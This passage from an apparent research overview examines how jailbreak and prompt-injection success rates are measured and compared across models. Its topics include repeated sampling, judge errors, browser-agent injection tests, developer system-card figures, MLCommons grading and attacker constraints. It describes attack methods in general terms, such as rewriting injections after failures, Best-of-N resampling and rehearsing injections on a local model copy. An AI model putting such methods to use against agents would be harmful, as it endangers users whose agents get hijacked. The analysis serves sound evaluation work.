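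Averaging several grades for each response before applying the cut-off avoids both problems. *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) tested repeated grading on 30 responses with varying degrees of sycophancy (flattery and excessive agreement). As the judge's temperature rose from 0 to 0.5 and then 1, the standard deviation of five scores for the same response rose from 0.07 to 0.59 and then 1.01. The average scores still put the responses in nearly the same order, and their correlation with the responses' true levels was about 0.88 at every temperature. This was a fairly easy test, because the responses came from three widely separated levels. Averaging also can't correct a consistent mistake. If a judge wrongly grades a translated request as a harmful answer, it will probably do so all five times.

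### How much of the rise survives

In Beyer and colleagues' comparison of models, GCG's success rate on Gemma 3 1B rose from 25% with one response to 73% with fifty. Their correction for false positives, which treats the judge's mistakes as independent, barely changes that rise.

The opposite assumption is that the judge's flags on a request's responses are either all correct or all wrong. Then the share of real successes is the measured rate times the judge's precision. With the team's precision figures of 59% and 54%, Gemma's rate rises from 15% to 39%, about half as many points as before. The same calculation for Llama 3.1 8B reduces a rise from 32% to 65% to one from 19% to 35%. Even if precision were only 22% throughout, as in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Gemma's rate would triple, from about 5% to 16%.

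Repeated sampling finds more harmful responses, and better judging reduces this increase without removing it. Judging errors can more easily reverse the ranking of two models. If 50% of the successes on Gemma and 57% of those on Llama were real after fifty responses, Llama would be very slightly less safe. A difference of that size is plausible because *A Coin Flip for Safety* found the responses of smaller models slightly harder to judge, and Gemma is the smaller of the two.

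The gap between the circuit-breaker model and the deeply aligned one (11% and 52% after fifty responses) is much harder to attribute to judge error. For the two to be equally safe, judged successes on the circuit-breaker model would have to be nearly five times as likely to be real. If anything, they are probably less likely to be real, because circuit breakers tend to make a model produce garbled text, which is harder for judges to assess.

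## Tests of commercial models and public benchmarks

Most of the experiments so far used open models, which testers can control more fully than commercial ones. But the clearest case of two models changing places in a ranking comes from a test of commercial products. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models as browser agents, which read web pages and carry out tasks for a user. The attacks were prompt injections, which are instructions planted in a page to make the agent do something the user didn't ask for. The success rates therefore measure how often the agents followed planted instructions, and aren't comparable with rates for harmful requests.

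Each of the 1,024 tasks began with an existing injection, usually from a real website. A checker examined the agent's answer and any changes to files or messages to see whether the attacker's goal had been met. If not, one model analysed the failure and another rewrote the injection, changing its wording, format or position on the page, so later attempts did not merely resample the same injection. The search stopped at the first success or after 64 attempts.

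| Target model | First attempt | Up to 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 65.23% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.59% | 78.81% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.59% | 95.41% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 30.66% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.93% | 92.87% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.93% | 95.02% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 4.00% | 93.55% |

On the first attempt, the attack succeeded on five tasks with GPT-5.5 and 21 with Sonnet 5. If the two were equally safe, a split at least that uneven would happen no more than about once in 400 tests. After up to 64 attempts, GPT-5.5 looks less safe by almost 35 points. Chance can't plausibly explain either gap, though it could plausibly explain the reversal between Gemma and Llama in the earlier test of small open models. Seven of the 21 pairs of models change order, and the three largest changes all involve Sonnet 5.

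### Revision or repetition

Chen and colleagues did not send the original injections 64 times for comparison, but the first-attempt success rates limit how much repetition alone could achieve. At GPT-5.5's measured rate of 0.49%, 64 independent attempts with the same injection would succeed on at most 27% of tasks. If its true rate were 1.1%, the top of the 95% interval, the limit would be 52%. The measured 65% exceeds both limits, so rewriting the injections must have helped. For Sonnet 5 the limit is 73%, so repetition alone could explain its rise to 31%. That would happen, for example, if about 31% of tasks each had a 6.6% chance of success per attempt and the rest had none.

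The first column measures how well a model resists text that is already on the web, most of it probably written for other systems, and the second measures how well it resists an attacker who studies its failures. GPT-5.5 may be the safer of the two models for a user whose agent encounters only old injections.

A separate test with one attempt per page supports that. Its judge counted any move towards the injected instruction as following it, even if the attacker's goal wasn't fully met. Sonnet 5 followed the injection on at least 19.7% of pages. GPT-5.5 followed it on no more than about 5%, the sum of the 2% of pages where it followed an injection it could also detect and the 3% of injections it failed to detect. The order matches the first-attempt column, but Sonnet 5's rate is about ten times as high as it is there, probably because of the looser standard and the different set-up.

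The final rates also depended on the attacker's goal. When the attacker only wanted to change the agent's answer, the rates were 81% for GPT-5.5 and 41% for Sonnet 5. When the attacker wanted the agent to take an action, such as sending a message, they were 29% and 8%. A test made up mostly of action goals would make both models look much safer without changing their order.

### What developers publish

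Anthropic's own tests put GPT-5.5 and Sonnet 5 in the same order as the 64-attempt column. Its July 2026 system card (a report on a model's capabilities and safety) for Claude Opus 5 includes results from an external prompt-injection benchmark. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 20.8% of the time against GPT-5.5 and 5.9% against Sonnet 5.

Opus 5 had the lowest rate on that benchmark, at 0.2% for one attempt and 2.0% within 15 attempts. The rates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were 3.1% and 20.0%. A few extra attempts against Opus 5 would not close this gap. Even if every scenario were equally vulnerable, an attacker would need about 110 attempts to reach 20.0%.

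All models in this comparison used extended thinking, meaning they wrote out their reasoning before acting. Anthropic warns that the result for Gemini 3.1 Pro isn't directly comparable, because that model was a target in the competition that supplied the attacks. Attacks developed against a model may work unusually well on it.

For its own models, Anthropic also publishes both the share of attempts that succeeded and the share of scenarios with at least one success. The first is close to a one-response rate and the second is an any-of-k rate, with k = 200 for coding and computer use and k = 10 for browsing. These are the results with thinking and without extra safeguards:

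| Model | Coding, attempts | Coding, scenarios | Computer use, attempts | Computer use, scenarios | Browsing, attempts | Browsing, scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 0.54% | 1 of 14 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.31% | 7 of 40 | 2.25% | 4 of 14 | 0.93% | 9 of 129 |
| Mythos 5 | 0.45% | 8 of 40 | 0.82% | 4 of 14 | 29.7% | 71 of 129 |
| Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 23 of 40 | 7.14% | 7 of 14 | 31.5% | 81 of 129 |

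Within each environment, the four models rank in the same order by success rate per attempt as by number of scenarios in which attackers succeed, apart from one tie. In coding, however, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 rank differently on the two measures when Anthropic adds a safeguard that inspects incoming text. Sonnet 5 then has the lower rate per attempt (0.09% against 0.18%), but attackers succeed against it in five scenarios and against Opus 5 in four, a difference too small to support a ranking.

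The rows for Opus 5 are a real example of how the spread of successes across scenarios matters. The model's success rate per attempt was almost the same in coding and computer use, but the about 45 successes in coding were spread over 13 scenarios, while all 15 or so in computer use came from one. After 200 attempts, the any-of-k rate was 33% in coding and 7% in computer use.

The environment changes the order of models more than the number of attempts does. Mythos 5 and Opus 5 are too close to separate in coding, but in browsing the attacks succeeded in 71 scenarios with Mythos 5 and 11 with Opus 5. Turning off thinking also raised Opus 4.8's attack success rate per attempt from 7% to 17% in coding, but lowered it from 32% to 18% in browsing. In computer use, Sonnet 5 was well ahead of Opus 4.8 with thinking on, but the two were almost level with it off, at 6.0% and 6.2%.

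The coding attacks are also limited because Anthropic's testers tuned the attacker against earlier models before using it on the new ones. In 200 attempts, such an attacker may find less than one that learns from Opus 5's own responses.

### Older models and other developers

Anthropic has published such curves for several models, and those for the older models rise steeply. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong attacks succeeded against Opus 4.5 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100. If every scenario had been equally vulnerable, the last two figures would have been 38% and 99%. The success rate within ten attempts was therefore nearly as high as it could have been, and the next 90 attempts were mostly made on much harder scenarios.

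VentureBeat reports that the attack success rate against Claude Opus 4.6 in computer use rose from 17.8% on one attempt to 78.6% within 200 attempts. Safeguards lowered the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%. The two 200-attempt rates match 11 and 8 scenarios out of 14, so the apparent 21-point benefit may reflect a difference of three scenarios.

Other developers publish less. In a comparison of safety documents from 2026, VentureBeat found a single injection score for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, based on known attacks, and none for Google's Gemini 3 models. GPT-5.5's best result in Chen and colleagues' test was also against known attacks, so a reader could not have predicted the rise to 65% from OpenAI's score alone.

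In January 2025, the US AI Safety Institute (now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation) repeated hijacking attacks 25 times against an agent that used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. Because the institute repeated the same attacks, its result is closer to plain resampling than Chen and colleagues' is.

System prompts are another setting that developers sometimes disclose. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models did. The safety instructions in the system prompt of claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, improved the results. A ranking of models alone may therefore differ from a ranking of the chat services that use them.

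### From JailbreakBench to MLCommons

Public benchmarks fix the procedure to make results comparable. In JailbreakBench, Chao and colleagues used temperature 0 for all four target models, including the commercial GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The order of the models still depended on the attack. PAIR succeeded on none of the requests to Llama 2 and 34% of those to GPT-4, while LAA succeeded more often on Llama 2 (90%) than on GPT-4 (78%).

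Chao and colleagues listed the average number of queries beside each success rate where they could count them, but many later papers did not. LAA needed 25 queries per request for Llama 2 and about 1,000 for GPT-4. Those figures exclude the queries its inventors had already used to prepare the prompt template and starting suffix, so even a careful query count can miss part of the attacker's effort.

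For *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks, ran about 12,000 public requests on 12 models. It kept the requests that at least two models answered unsafely, then ranked those by how many models answered safely. Two reviewers chose 24 of the top 75 in each of 11 hazard categories, for a total of 264. The selection favours requests that most models refuse but a few answer, so the resulting rates are a poor guide to how models handle a typical harmful request.

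Eight open models then received each request in plain form and as rewritten by various attacks. MLCommons used 12 attacks but left one out of the results because its judges could not handle it. It chose the settings for each attack using about 15 requests that were not in the test. A version of Qwen 2.5 7B both helped write one attack's prompts and was among the eight models tested, but MLCommons calculates that this overlap could not have changed the model's grade.

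Each response came from a fresh conversation, and no attack adapted to earlier replies. MLCommons records the decoding settings but doesn't publish them. Each model evidently answered each plain request once, because 24 requests to eight models make 192 responses, and every published category rate is a multiple of 1/192.

A panel of language models gave each response two scores from 0 to 2, one for treating the harmful behaviour as acceptable and one for giving practical help. In most categories, a 2 on either score makes the response a violation.

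### What the grades can separate

MLCommons turns a model's violation rate into a grade by comparing it with the rate of a reference model, the second-best of the smaller models on plain requests:

| Grade | Violation rate |
|---|---|
| Excellent | At most 0.1% of responses |
| Very good | At most half the reference rate |
| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference rate |
| Fair | From 1.5 to just under 3 times the reference rate |
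| Poor | At least 3 times the reference rate |

These bands are so wide that if the reference rate were 20%, models with rates of 11% and 29% would both be "Good", although one fails more than twice as often as the other. Models near a boundary can also get different grades by chance. Suppose that on the 264 plain requests the reference model violates the standard 10% of the time and another model 15%. The ratio is 1.5, the boundary between "Good" and "Fair". If the two sets of responses are treated as independent, the ratio's 95% interval runs from about 0.9 to 2.4.

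A model can only be graded "Excellent" on plain requests if it has no violations, since even one in 264 is a rate of 0.4%, which is too high for that grade. Even with no violations, its true rate could still be 1.1%. The grades under attack are based on about 2,900 responses per model, but these all derive from the same 264 requests, so they provide less information than 2,900 independent responses would.

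The judges' false positives still distort the results when every model is compared with the same reference. Suppose the reference has a true violation rate of 5% and another model 20%. If the judges catch 84% of violations, as in MLCommons' own check, and wrongly flag 10% of harmless responses, the measured rates are about 14% and 25%. The ratio falls from 4 to 1.8, and the model's grade changes from "Poor" to "Fair". MLCommons measured a false-positive rate of 38%, which would shrink the ratio even more, but the rate must be much lower for ordinary refusals, because the judges flagged only three of the 192 responses to plain requests about violent crime.

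The published results also show that a fixed set of attacks may find little. On average, attacks raised the violation rate from 11.1% to 18.7%. The rate rose by an average of about 21 percentage points for the three smaller models, so the average change for the five larger ones must have been roughly zero. Three of those five had fewer violations under attack than on plain requests. MLCommons lists several possible reasons, including models that recognise a jailbreak by its form, models that fail to understand an encoded request, and mistakes by the judges.

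GPT-OSS 120B, one of the larger models, had an increase of 3.3 points when tested with one response to each known attack. When He and colleagues tested the same model with Best-of-N, the attack succeeded on 74% of requests within 100 responses. The two tests used different requests and judges, so the size of the contrast is uncertain. But a small increase in a single-response test is clearly poor evidence that a model resists someone who keeps trying.

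The benchmark can therefore distinguish models whose violation rates differ severalfold, but it can't rank models with the same grade. MLCommons doesn't attempt finer comparisons. It withholds each model's results for individual hazards because it can't yet give margins of error that include the judges' mistakes.

### Models without a temperature setting

Testers can no longer apply JailbreakBench's procedure to several current models because these models don't let users choose a temperature. Chen and colleagues also asked models to detect injections, and set the temperature to 0 where they could. They couldn't do so with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra or Anthropic's Sonnet 5 and Fable 5.1. Tamba reports the same restriction for Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8.

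If a provider doesn't let users set the temperature, an outside tester can't run a greedy test, even as a control. Chen and colleagues' detection results mix models at temperature 0 with models at whatever setting the provider uses, so a small difference between two models may partly reflect their sampling settings. The same problem affects comparisons over time, such as one between a greedy result for GPT-4 from 2024 and a sampled result for GPT-5.5.

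Even at temperature 0, exact replication is unreliable because batching and hardware can change the output. A tester who can't set the temperature can at best reproduce the jailbreak success rate. Suppose a benchmark has 264 requests with one response each, and the average of p(1 − p) is 0.05, where p is a request's probability of success. Two runs on an unchanged model would then differ by up to about 3.8 percentage points 95% of the time. A larger difference would suggest that something had changed, but wouldn't show whether it was the model, its sampling settings or a filter.

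When temperature can't be set, other settings matter more. Chen and colleagues left reasoning effort and the thinking budget, which affect how much a model reasons before it answers, at the providers' defaults. Anthropic's results show that turning thinking on or off can more than double the attack success rate. A usable record of a test would include these settings, the exact model version, the date and every response.

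Being unable to set the temperature matters little for some purposes. Repeated sampling at the provider's default still estimates how often a single response is jailbroken under the settings users get. Attackers can't change the temperature either, although the Best-of-N attack also worked at temperature 0.

### Whether attackers can keep trying

Any-of-k rates apply only if the attacker gets k attempts. Anthropic describes its own tests as deliberately permissive on this point. Real attackers usually don't know the exact deployment they are attacking, and each further attempt raises the risk of detection.

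A simple model shows how much detection could matter. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and after each failure the provider closes the account with probability d. The chance that the attacker succeeds before losing the account is

p / (p + d − pd)

With p = 1% and d = 5%, this is 17%, however many attempts the attacker had planned. Without the threat of closure, 500 attempts would almost certainly succeed. But an attacker with ten accounts would have an 84% chance, if the provider didn't link them. (The values of d here are invented.)

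Detection can also reverse the ranking of two services. If another provider's model has p = 2% but each failure has a 20% chance of closing the account, the attacker's chance of success with one account is only 9%. A test of the models alone would rank this one as less robust, since each attempt is twice as likely to succeed, but the service is safer against this attacker.

Rate limits and prices are weaker obstacles. An hourly request limit delays an attacker but doesn't lower p, and repeated attempts can cost as little as they do with Best-of-N.

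Prompt injection needs a different calculation, because every agent that visits a page containing the injection gives the attacker another try without needing an account. If an injection worked on 0.49% of visits, the average first-attempt rate against GPT-5.5, 1,000 visits would lead to about five hijacked agents. Revising the injection is harder, since the attacker may not see why it failed. But an attacker who can use the same product could test versions there first and publish only the one that works.

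Filters are a stronger obstacle than prices, though tests with few attempts can exaggerate their value. Chen and colleagues put a detector in front of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite that blocked 95% of the pages with original injections:

| Attempts | No detector | With detector | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0% | 1.4% | 66% |
| 8 | 78.9% | 60.4% | 24% |
| 64 | 93.6% | 84.2% | 10% |

The detector also blocked 7% of clean pages, and the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed fell from 98% to 91%. Anthropic reports much better results for its browser product's strongest safeguards, which check both the incoming text and the agent's actions. With these safeguards, no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 scenarios with ten attempts each. If the scenarios were a random sample, the true share in which at least one of ten attempts would succeed could still be up to 2.3%.

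These limits don't apply to someone who runs an open model on their own computer. No provider can close their account or filter their requests, and, as MLCommons points out, developers can't centrally patch a model whose weights are public. An attacker making harmful requests to such a model could realistically sample hundreds or thousands of responses. An attacker who wants to hijack other people's agents still has to get past those agents' protections, but can first revise the injection on an identical copy of the model as often as needed.
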